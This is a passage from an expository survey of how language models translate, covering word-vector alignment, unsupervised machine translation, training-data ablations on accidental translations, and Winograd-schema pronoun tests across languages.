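A toy example in two dimensions shows how this works. In the English space, the first coordinate rises with talk of money and the second with talk of water, so "money" is (2, 0) and "water" is (0, 1). In the French space, *argent* is (0, 3) and *eau* is (−1, 0). With these two pairs as the dictionary,

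YXᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (6, 0),

and its decomposition has U with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), Σ with 6 and 1 on the diagonal, and V equal to the identity. W is therefore the same as U, a quarter turn that sends any point (a, b) to (−b, a). It sends "money" to (0, 2), which falls short of *argent* at (0, 3) because a rotation can't lengthen anything. The direction is right, though, and the program compares directions only. Its measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

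The example also includes three French words that were not in the dictionary: *poisson* (fish) at (−3, 1), *banque* at (−1, 5) and *rive* at (−6, 1).

| English word | Vector | After the rotation | Nearest French word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | *poisson* | 0.99 |
| bank, if most of the text is about finance | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | *banque* | 0.99 |
| bank, if the text uses both senses equally | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | *poisson* | 0.89 |

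The rotation translates "fish" correctly although no one supplied its translation. "Bank" always becomes *banque* if most of the text is about finance. If the two senses are equally common, their average lies between *banque* (0.83) and *rive* (0.81) and happens to be closest to a word that is wrong for both. No other rotation would solve this, because "bank" is a single point in English and its two senses are separate points in French.

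### Aligning two languages without a dictionary

The method described so far needs some known translations. Conneau, Lample and colleagues removed that requirement in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They used fastText vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on each language's Wikipedia, and searched for W in stages.

The first stage is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, classifies each vector as either rotated English or French. The program alternately adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and W to make it classify less accurately. If the discriminator ends up unable to tell the two apart, the rotated English vectors form a cloud with roughly the same shape and position as the French one. This stage uses only the 50,000 most frequent words, because the vectors of rare words are less reliable.

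The result is a rough rotation, which the next stage refines. Among frequent words, the program keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour. It uses these pairs as a dictionary to compute an improved rotation, W = UVᵀ. The program can repeat this stage, but further rounds usually add less than one percentage point.

The last stage corrects for hubs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some words are the nearest neighbour of a great many others, so a program that always takes the nearest word will offer the same few translations again and again. Conneau and colleagues therefore replace the plain cosine with

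CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y).

Here r(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped English word and its ten nearest French words, and r(y) is the average cosine between the French word and its ten nearest mapped English words. A hub is close to many mapped English words, so its r(y) is high, which lowers its score.

From English to Spanish, the adversarial stage alone found a correct translation for 69.8% of test words. Refinement raised this to 79.1%, and correcting for hubs raised it to 81.7%. The table compares the final accuracy for each language with that of the same method when it starts from a 5,000-word dictionary instead of the adversarial stage.

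| Language | From English, no dictionary | From English, with dictionary | Into English, no dictionary | Into English, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 25.3% |

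For the languages closest to English, the program did almost as well without a dictionary to learn from as with one, even though it then had only two unrelated collections of text. This supports the static-vector account, which predicts that a simple map should produce a usable dictionary.

However, it is unclear how unrelated the texts were, since Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same topics. For English and Italian, accuracy was 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia and 45.1% with vectors from an older web collection, and Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the difference in text. They also aligned pairs of English vector sets. Two sets from the same text matched perfectly, but the method had more trouble when one set came from Wikipedia and the other from a news archive.

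### Whether the spaces really have the same shape

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić challenged the assumption behind these methods, that word vectors are arranged in roughly the same way in different languages. They drew graphs in which lines connect each word to the words with the nearest vectors. Two such graphs are isomorphic if some pairing of their points makes the lines match exactly. The graph for the ten most frequent English nouns was not isomorphic to the graph for their German translations. For English and Spanish, the graphs were isomorphic in only one of ten random samples of frequent nouns.

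This test is very strict, since one changed neighbour is enough to fail it, and a rotation can work well despite many small mismatches. Søgaard and colleagues therefore added a graded measure. From each graph they compute a matrix called the Laplacian, which records how many lines each point has and where they go, and compare the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices:

Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + (λ₂ − μ₂)² + …

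where the λ's belong to one language and the μ's to the other. Δ is zero if the graphs have the same overall structure in this sense, and it grows as they diverge. They then ran Conneau and colleagues' method on new languages, and also ran a variant that replaces the adversarial start with a list of words spelled identically in both languages.

| Pair | Adversarial start | Start from identical spellings | Δ |
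|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

The zeros mostly reflect a failed search, so they are weak evidence against the static-vector account. The variant uses the same kind of rotation and the same vectors, so it would also have scored near zero if no usable rotation from English to Finnish existed. With different random starting numbers, the adversarial method also did about as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish in about one run in ten. The middle column matters more for the static-vector account. It shows that a rotation from English to Finnish exists but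 gets 28% of words right, about a third of the score for Spanish.

More text did not help the search. Accuracy was still zero with a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words. Accuracy also fell to almost zero for a closer pair of languages, English and Spanish, when one set of vectors came from, for example, parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. It fell to zero when the English vectors came from the version of word2vec that predicts neighbours from a word and the Spanish ones from the version that predicts a word from its neighbours. Spanish words mean the same whichever version is used, so the shape of a vector space evidently depends on a good deal besides meaning.

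Vectors for distant languages such as Finnish and English may match poorly because the languages are too different to share a space, or only because researchers train the vectors separately. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish between these explanations by training vectors on parallel text in two ways. One method trained each language's vectors separately and then aligned the two spaces. The other trained both languages' vectors together, using each word's vector to predict the words around it and the words around its counterpart in the translated sentence.

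For Finnish and English, joint training found the right word 65.2% of the time and separate training 26.3%. For Spanish the difference was small, 68.7% against 65.4%. Joint training also nearly removed the difference in shape between language pairs, with Δ between 26.5 and 32.8 for all four pairs in the study. Separate training gave 39.4 for German and 115.9 for Finnish. (These values come from much larger graphs and are not comparable with those in the table above.)

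So Finnish words can fit into a common space with English ones, and separate training is at least part of the problem. But the comparison is uneven, because joint training uses a list of which words correspond in a sentence and its translation, which is already most of a dictionary. Ormazabal and colleagues warn against reading the result as a claim that joint methods are superior, since those methods need parallel text and the alignment methods don't. The Finnish text was also only about a tenth the size of the Spanish.

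Researchers have tried to work around the mismatch in other ways. Søgaard and colleagues found that using vectors with 40 numbers instead of 300 raised the score for Finnish from near zero to 15.3% and for Greek to 24.2%, but lowered it for Spanish to 50.3%. The gains probably came because smaller vectors leave out some peculiarities of each language. Nakashole and Flauger argued in 2018 that a linear map fits well only within small regions of the space. *LNMap* (2020) therefore drops the assumption of equal shapes and uses a non-linear map. Such a map may produce a better dictionary, but it is weaker evidence for the static-vector account, because a more flexible map may itself do more of the translating that the account attributes to the vectors.

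### From words to sentences

Translating word by word works poorly even with a good dictionary. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, built a French–English dictionary from aligned vectors that was right for 84% of words. They then translated news sentences word by word and scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The word-by-word translations from French into English scored 10.09, while those from a neural network trained on parallel text scored 26.13.

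Word order explains part of the gap, so they next used a language model trained on English to swap neighbouring words wherever this made the sentence more probable. That added less than two points. Their full system goes much further. It has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a sequence of hidden states, and a decoder, which produces a sentence from them. Both languages share the same encoder and decoder, and the aligned word vectors serve as the starting input. Training combines these tasks:

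- Denoising. The program takes a real sentence, drops about one word in ten, shuffles the rest slightly, and trains the network to restore the original. This does the work of a language model, since the network has to learn what well-formed sentences look like.
- Back-translation. The program translates a real French sentence into English with the current system, which at the start is just the word-by-word dictionary. It then trains the network to recover the French original from this poor English. The text that the network has to produce is always genuine, however bad the input. Better translations then provide better training material for the next round.
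- An adversarial task like the one for word vectors, which makes the hidden states of French and English sentences hard to tell apart.

At about the same time, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) presented a similar system without the adversarial task. Both groups tested their systems on the same news articles.

| System | English to French | French to English |
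|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues: word by word | 6.28 | 10.09 |
| with reordering by a language model | 6.68 | 11.69 |
| with the best possible reordering | 10.12 | 20.64 |
| full system | 15.05 | 14.31 |
| same network, trained on parallel text | 27.97 | 26.13 |
| Artetxe and colleagues: word by word | 6.25 | 9.98 |
| denoising only | 5.33 | 7.28 |
| denoising and back-translation | 15.13 | 15.56 |

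For the row showing the best possible reordering, Lample and colleagues used the human translation to put the dictionary's words in the best order. From French into English, this would have scored 20.64, well above their full system. The static vectors had therefore found many of the right English words, and much of the remaining error was in word order. From English into French, even the best order scores only 10.12. The full system scores higher, so it must have replaced some of the words. The score is probably lower in this direction because French has more forms of each verb and adjective, and the dictionary offers only one.

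Artetxe and colleagues found that a network trained only on denoising translated worse than the dictionary alone. Denoising trains the network to restore sentences within one language, so it does not learn to translate. Adding back-translation nearly tripled the score for translation into French.

Lample and colleagues also tested their system on photo captions with parts of it removed. After one round of training, the full system scored 27.48 from English into French. It scored 25.29 without the aligned vectors as a starting point, 25.44 without back-translation, and 8.78 without either. The system needs some initial link between the languages, but it can work with only the vectors or only the word-by-word translations made with them.

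Researchers soon improved on these scores. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that uses vectors for whole phrases to build a table of phrase translations, then combines the table with a language model and a simple model of word order. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, reached 28.1 BLEU from English into French, when the best systems trained on parallel text scored about 41. Later systems dropped the aligned word vectors. According to *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (2020), they got strong results by starting instead from a deep network trained on text in many languages.

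None of these systems supports the claim that static word vectors explain sentence translation. Their encoders compute hidden states that depend on the rest of the sentence, and the gain over the dictionary comes from training those encoders and their decoders. BLEU scores can't show whether the hidden states hold word meanings in context or something closer to the situation the sentence describes.

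### Vectors for whole texts

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) studies embedding models, which are deep networks that turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that search programs can compare texts. It introduces vec2vec, a method that converts one model's vector for a text into the vector another model would give it. The method needs no examples of the same text in both models, much as Conneau and colleagues needed no dictionary to align two languages. The result can look like a revival of the static-vector account, but the vectors it converts come from deep networks.

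The converted vector had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true one, and the correct text was the nearest match up to 100% of the time. How much vec2vec helped depended on the pair of models. When two models shared a backbone, the pretrained network they were built from, their vectors were already similar enough to match texts about as well without conversion. When the backbones differed, the simpler methods did about as well as random guessing, and vec2vec did far better. It also worked, though less well, with CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

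Others have since looked for simpler ways to do this. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same alignment with linear transformations like W. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) assumes that distances among neighbouring vectors stay similar from one model to another, which is weaker than assuming that the two spaces have the same shape throughout.

But even if a rotation were enough, this would not show that static embeddings are. A deep network computes a text embedding by combining the words across its layers, so the embedding can reflect word order, which an average of static vectors loses. The network has already done this difficult work before the alignment begins. vec2vec also converts vectors into vectors, so it never has to write a French sentence. If the result supports any of the three accounts, it supports the contextual-meaning account, which predicts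 that different networks will represent the same meaning in similar ways. Even that support is weak, because models trained on similar text may resemble each other for other reasons.

### What a dictionary of vectors leaves out

Static vectors can recognise a sentence's translation surprisingly well, though writing the translation would take more. Conneau and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in an English sentence, giving rare words more weight, rotated the result, and looked for the closest of 200,000 Italian sentences from the European Parliament. The closest was the correct translation 65.9% of the time, without a dictionary or any information about word order. Few sentences in such a collection contain nearly the same words, so knowing roughly which words occur is usually enough to find the right one.

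Word-by-word translation falls short partly because it lacks grammar. When Conneau and colleagues translated Esperanto into English this way, a sentence that should begin "I sometimes talk to my neighbor" began "sorry sometimes speaks with my neighbor". The first word is wrong, and so is the verb ending. Esperanto verbs have the same form for every subject, so a program can't tell from *parolas* alone whether to write "speak" or "speaks". It has to look at the subject, *mi* ("I"), two words earlier. Once *mi* is translated correctly, a language model of English could fix the verb ending without any information about the speaker or the neighbor.

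Other errors concern meaning. In one of Lample and colleagues' captions, the dictionary translated *debout* ("standing") as "seated". The two words appear in the same kinds of sentences, so their vectors are close, like those of "up" and "down". One round of training fixed this error. Artetxe and colleagues' full system still translated *octobre* as "May" and the number 1,073 as 1,064. Months appear in such similar contexts that nothing in the monolingual text forced the system to distinguish them.

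A fixed word vector can't separate a word's senses, which is the limit that matters most for the other two accounts. Another caption describes *une femme aux cheveux roses*, a woman with pink hair. *Roses* can be the flowers or the plural of "pink", and the dictionary produced "a woman at hair roses". After three rounds of training, the full system wrote "a woman with pink hair", so the network must have used the words around *roses*. The word next to it, *cheveux* ("hair"), would have been enough.

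## Training-data experiments on where translation ability comes from

The unsupervised systems that learned to translate *cheveux roses* as "pink hair" were deliberately trained without translations. Large language models, however, are trained on web pages, books and forum posts, which contain many sentences that appear near their translations. A model may translate well simply because it has learned from these examples.

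If a model translates mostly by retrieving and recombining translations from its training text, it may need neither a map between word vectors nor a model of the situation the text describes. Researchers have tested this idea by removing translations from the training text or adding them, then measuring how well the model translates.

### Translations in PaLM's training text

PaLM is a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Its developers did not deliberately include translation examples, but Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found many in its training data. They used a program to label each token with its language, and counted a passage as bilingual if it had a long enough run of English and of another language. About 1.4% of passages were bilingual. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, 20% contained translations and another 20%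 contained related content, such as a summary of a text in the other language. Most of the others cited foreign names and titles, switched languages in conversation, or had unrelated English and French text on the same page.

To count the translations, the researchers turned every sentence in the bilingual passages into a vector and paired English sentences with foreign ones whose vectors were close. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of all passages, and more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. The true number is higher, since the method doesn't count translations of single words or translations between two other languages.

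The accidental translations in PaLM's training text are numerous and good enough to train a decent French translator. A conventional translation network trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. This doesn't show that PaLM itself learned to translate from them.

Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, removing one kind of text at a time and replacing it with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

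| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text at all | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, yet the smaller model lost more than half its score when trained without them. The larger model lost only 1.8 points, or 3 points when the prompt included five example translations. Larger models may need fewer translations, or they may learn more from the ones the filter missed. A model trained only on "English" scored 17.3, but its ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet. This suggests that leftover foreign text matters, since some always gets past a language filter, though similar spelling probably helped too. No one knows whether the trend continues up to the full PaLM, which was not retrained.

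### Translations of single words

Their filter looked for whole sentences, so it would have missed a news item that gives a newspaper's name in English and then in Chinese. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, suspected that such fragments explain why models can still translate after researchers remove the sentence pairs. They searched English and Chinese web text for three kinds of accidental bilingual text:

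- Sentence-aligned text has a sentence and its translation close together.
- Word-aligned text has one or more words and their translation close together, but not a whole sentence.
- Code-switched text mixes the languages in related content without translating anything.

Together, these kinds of text appeared in less than 5% of documents, and sentence-aligned text was by far the rarest. The Chinese part of one collection had about 2,500 documents with aligned sentences and almost 2 million with aligned words.

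They then continued training BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual model, on each kind of text. As a control, they trained other copies on the same number of random examples from the original collection. The scores below come from COMET, a neural network that rates translations, and each translation prompt included five examples. The original model scored 54.55 into English and 67.88 into Chinese.

| Added text | Into English | Random control | Into Chinese | Random control |
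|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-aligned | 61.57 | 55.26 | 69.98 | 63.71 |
| Word-aligned | 60.77 | 57.47 | 72.47 | 68.23 |
| Code-switched | 59.22 | 57.95 | 69.35 | 69.26 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that word-aligned text helps about as much as sentence-aligned text, and sometimes more. This holds for text as it occurs on the web, where aligned words are much more common, but it doesn't show that a translated word helps as much as a translated sentence. The word-aligned set was about three times as large, yet the model trained on it improved less over its control in both translation directions. BLOOM had already been trained on some bilingual text, and a larger version with 7.1 billion parameters gained little from any of these additions.

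They also trained a model from scratch on text with no bilingual content, deleting every Latin letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English. The model was too weak to produce readable translations, so they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. The correct Chinese translation had a perplexity of 243 by itself and 180 when it followed the English sentence and five example translations. In the other direction, the Chinese sentence made the English translation less probable, raising its perplexity from 66 to 82.

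Fu and colleagues call this a slight translation signal, and even that may overstate the result. The signal disappeared when they replaced digits in the training text with number words. They think shared digits act as anchors from which the model gradually aligns the two languages. A simpler possibility is that the model copied numbers, since a "2021" in an English news sentence makes "2021" likely in the Chinese one. The example translations in the prompt may also have lowered the perplexity just by showing the model some Chinese news. A control with an unrelated English sentence in place of the real one would help settle this.

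### Adding and removing translations in 2026

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest removal experiment so far. The researchers trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. For each language pair, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without its bilingual documents, which made up about 2% of the total. Removing these documents lowered average BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the code-switched documents, which are five times as common, raised it to 12.4.

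The documents with translations included theses with abstracts in two languages, Airbnb listings and online dictionaries, so this result can't separate the effect of translated sentences from that of translated words. In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov (2025) doubts that accidental translations can explain how well language models translate, partly because they are such a small share of the training text. Shao and colleagues' result conflicts with this argument. Translations made up about 0.3% of the text in their experiment, yet restoring them recovered most of the points lost.

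Balashov also points out that translations on the web rarely directly follow their originals. He proposes that models learn to translate in two ways. "Local" learning uses a sentence and its translation within a single stretch of training text. "Global" learning uses related material in documents that the model never processes together, such as English and German reports of the same event. The 9.8 points that remained without bilingual documents could come from global learning. They could also come from bilingual text left in the training data, because the filter targeted documents with a substantial mix of languages and would probably miss a page with one foreign name in brackets.

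The score dropped to 9.8 both because the model trained without bilingual documents often wrote in the wrong language and because its translations were worse even when the language was right. In a sample of translations from English to German, it wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the ordinary model. Most of the other outputs were in English. A failure like this may be weak evidence of how well a model knows German. Briakou and colleagues found that PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69% when they labelled each translation with the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:" instead of "French:". But when Shao and colleagues counted only the outputs in German, the model trained without bilingual documents still scored 7.7 BLEU, against 17.4 for the ordinary model. It kept the gist but lost details, for example by leaving out "immediately"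 or translating "his kids" as *seine Familie* ("his family").

They also checked whether the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were still close together. In a middle layer, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 92.5% of the time, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. For single words, the figure was 55.1%, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary model. So a model can represent a sentence much like its translation and still translate badly. This makes sense because even averaged word vectors can often pick out a sentence's translation.

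In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish text, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of it. By the end of training, the hidden states of English sentences and their Finnish translations corresponded about equally well in all four models. A steering vector that switched the output from English to Finnish also worked about equally well in each. The translations may have helped this correspondence develop faster early in training and slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond to only one language.

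Leino and Tiedemann did not test translation, so their result is compatible with the collapse that Shao and colleagues found. They warn that their ordinary web text may contain translations. They also took 5% of every model's text from the translation collection to keep the subject matter similar, so the 0% model may have trained on both halves of some pairs, though not side by side.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, go further by using separate models for each language, trained on text that isn't parallel. A single rotation still maps hidden states from one model to another, and the match improves with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. Fitting the rotation requires translated sentences, but the models were trained without them, so the similarity that makes the rotation possible must come from the languages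 and what people write in them.

These experiments suggest that models can develop similar representations across languages without seeing translations, but that they learn much of how to translate accurately from examples of translations. The contextual-meaning account predicts the similar representations, which are evidently not enough for accurate translation. However, *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on nine languages without deliberately added translations could translate 32% of test words, though some accidental translations remained in its training text.

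Removing training data shows where an ability comes from, but not what form it takes inside the model. Suppose a model chooses correctly between *laissé* and *quitté*, and a copy trained without translations does not. The original may have learned from translations to pick the verb by a shortcut, or it may have learned which verb goes with which situation and use a record of who was rich to decide. Removing the translations would do the same damage in both cases. Stored translations also cannot be the whole explanation, because most sentences people ask a model to translate are not in its training text. The model has to combine parts of what it learned, and something inside it has to determine which parts fit.

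### Languages described only in the prompt

Researchers can also control what a model has seen by testing it on a language that is missing from its training text. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, but a linguist has written a grammar of it. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that put this grammar and a word list into the prompt and asked models to translate. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) and Google's Gemini team (2024) found that models did reasonably well, but worse than a person who didn't speak Kalamang and had the same materials.

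The materials also included example sentences with translations, and most of the benefit seems to have come from these. Tanzer and colleagues found that the examples were critical, and Aycock and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that models gained much less from the grammatical explanations. This fits the removal experiments, where translations also mattered most. However, the Kalamang sentences are about familiar things, so a model can fill gaps in its knowledge of the language by guessing what a speaker would probably say.

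Petty and colleagues avoid this by inventing both languages. They use a synchronous grammar, in which every rule has one half for each language. In their illustration with English and Japanese, the rule

VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

says that a verb phrase consists of a verb and then a noun phrase in English, and the reverse in Japanese. Other rules pair up words, such as "open" with *akemasu*. Applying the rules turns "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. In the real tests the words are made up, so that *rutsal*, for instance, translates as *bodnodfuwtad*. The model gets the grammar and one sentence, with no example translations, and only an exact match with the correct translation counts.

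GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy dropped sharply as grammars grew towards several thousand rules, roughly the number a human language would need, and also fell for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order between the languages made almost no difference, but changing the script did, and GPT-5 got every sentence wrong when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving words untranslated and omitting words.

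The successes show that explicit rules can be enough, at least for short sentences. *Rutsal* has no typical neighbours in the training text, so a model could not have learned a useful word vector for it, and the word refers to nothing in the world. The successes are therefore counterexamples both to the claim that all translation needs a world model and to the claim that it all depends on static embeddings. They don't show that a model uses rules like these to translate English into French, which it learned to do in a very different way.

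The invented languages also lack the ambiguity that makes Bar-Hillel's examples hard. Petty and colleagues pair each word with a specific counterpart, and acknowledge that many choices in real translation depend on context that a grammar doesn't contain. A synchronous grammar could list both *parc* and *stylo* as translations of "pen", but it would have no rule for choosing between them in "The box is in the pen".

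## Sentences whose translation depends on facts about the world

Other researchers have collected sentences that are ambiguous in a way these invented languages are not. Grammar and a dictionary allow two translations of each sentence, and which one is right depends on the situation. Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen" is an early example. Researchers test a system by giving it many such sentences and counting how often it chooses the right translation.

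### The trophy and the suitcase

Many of these tests use Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Terry Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis included one in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Davis (2016) points out in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that Winograd was thinking of translation. In French, "they" should be *ils*, for the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it should be *elles*, for the women. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a collection of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test.

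The best-known pair is "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small". French has no neutral pronoun to use here. *Trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so the pronoun has to agree with one or the other:

- *Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'il est trop grand.* (The trophy is too big.)
- *Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'elle est trop petite.* (The suitcase is too small.)

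Either pronoun would be grammatical in either sentence. Readers choose the right one because they know that an object can be too big for a container and a container too small for an object. Davis requires that simple word associations not be enough to find the answer. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so neither adjective should occur much more often with one noun than with the other. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails this requirement, since pills can't be pregnant.

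The table adds two stranger sentences to the pair and shows the pronoun that each of four methods would choose.

| English sentence | Always the same pronoun | "Big" means the trophy, "small" the suitcase | After "not fit", "too big" means the first noun, "too small" the second | Work out the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. | *il* | *il* | *il* | *il* |
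| The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too small. | *il* (wrong) | *elle* | *elle* | *elle* |
| The suitcase does not fit in the trophy because it is too big. | *il* (wrong) | *il* (wrong) | *elle* | *elle* |
| The trophy does not fit over the suitcase because it is too small. | *il* | *elle* (wrong) | *elle* (wrong) | *il* |

On the static-vector account, "it" has one vector and therefore one translation, so a system would always use the same pronoun and get exactly one sentence of each Winograd pair right.

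The contextual-meaning account allows for better results. A network could learn which noun "too big" usually describes from many sentences about things that don't fit. It should then do well with familiar phrasing and make mistakes in odd situations, such as someone trying to lower an upturned trophy cup over a suitcase. The world-model account predicts the right pronoun in all four sentences and in any rewording of them, because rewording doesn't change what has to go where. However, a network could learn a separate pattern for "fit over" and then get all four right without modelling the situation. Varied test sentences make that explanation less plausible but can't rule it out.

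### Choosing the pronoun

In July 2016, Davis could not construct any English sentence that Google Translate, Bing or Yandex would translate with a feminine plural pronoun. They even translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine *ils*, though "they" can only be the girls. Masculine forms are probably more common in text, so always using them is a reasonable strategy for a program that can't tell which gender is right. Since the programs failed even when no knowledge of the world was necessary, their failure on Winograd schemas was weak evidence about whether they had such knowledge.

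In a follow-up, Davis (2020) tested Google Translate and DeepL on 37 pairs of sentences based on 23 schemas. Google got both sentences right in three pairs and DeepL in four. In nearly all the others, the program used the same pronoun twice, such as *il* for both the big trophy and the small suitcase. Random guessing would get about nine pairs right, so both programs did worse than chance on pairs. Each still got a little over half of the individual sentences right, which might look like partial understanding if the pairs were ignored.

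Davis reports 14 of the schemas in two versions, usually with the men and women swapped, and neither program solved both versions of any of them. For example, DeepL chose the right pronouns when Joan and Susan phoned Jim and Mark and "they" were either unsuccessful or unavailable, but when Jim and Mark made the call, it used *ils* in both sentences.

Emelin and Sennrich (2021), in *Wino-X*, built a much larger test that helps to separate the masculine habit from a lack of knowledge. They started from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 English problems in the style of Winograd schemas, and kept suitable ones about physical objects. They paired each sentence with two German, French or Russian translations that differ in the gender of the pronoun. A system passes if it gives the correct translation the lower perplexity,

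exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it assigns to the translation's n tokens, each given the English sentence and the tokens before it. Emelin and Sennrich tested three translation networks for each language. They then trained the largest conventional one further on some of the schemas and tested it on 1,000 others.

| | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
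| Test sentences | 3,774 | 2,988 | 2,238 |
| Bilingual people, on a sample of 100 | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Best of the three networks | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| After further training on schemas | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| With an added penalty for preferring the wrong pronoun | 56% | 59% | 53% |

People scored below 100% partly because some of the translations, which Google Translate produced, contain errors. The networks did no better than guessing. For German and Russian, they favoured particular genders, in line with how often each pronoun occurred in the training text. Further training cut the measured preference by 71% for German, but accuracy hardly changed, so the preference was not the main problem.

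A better explanation is that the networks made little use of the word that decides the answer. Emelin and Sennrich replaced the vector of the decisive word, such as "big" or "small", with zeros and measured how much the probability of the right pronoun changed. The decisive word mattered only slightly more than other words, and in some networks no more. The penalty increased the decisive word's influence in German and French, where accuracy also rose.

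They also tested XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages, by having it fill a gap with one of the two nouns. After training on the English WinoGrande problems, its accuracy rose from 53% to 67% in English and from 53% to 60% in German, even though none of those problems were in German. So what it learned was partly independent of language. Both the contextual-meaning account and the world-model account predict this, the latter because facts such as the relative sizes of trophies and suitcases don't depend on the language used to describe them.

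### Ambiguous words and structures

The situation a sentence describes can decide the translation of ambiguous words and structures as well as pronouns. For *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) had linguists write 1,200 Chinese sentences in pairs, with a right and a wrong English translation for each sentence. Some pairs use one word in two senses, such as a word that means "attack" in a sentence about an army and "research" in a sentence about a technical problem. In other pairs, the structure is ambiguous. One phrase can mean "repair the legs of the table" or "the leg that repairs the table", and replacing the word "leg" with "hammer" makes the second structure the sensible one.

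A transformer trained on nine million pairs of Chinese and English sentences gave the right translation the higher probability 60.1% of the time. The test sentences came in pairs that needed different readings, but the model chose the same reading for both sentences in 69% of these pairs, so it got one right and one wrong. These figures imply that it got both right in only about 26% of the test pairs, less than half its score on single sentences.

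The transformer did best, at 65.6%, on ambiguous structures resolvable without further context. He et al. noticed that many of these can be resolved from words that often occur together, such as "leg" and "table". Accuracy fell from about 67% on the shortest sentences to 51% on the longest. Both results would fit a transformer that relies on nearby words.

A system may not need the Chinese source to choose the right translation. In 93.7% of cases, a reader can tell from the English alone which translation makes sense, and the language model BERT picked the right one in 71.2% of these without seeing the source. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theory, this is the role of the prior, which rates how plausible a text is. A translator could score well on this set by producing plausible English.

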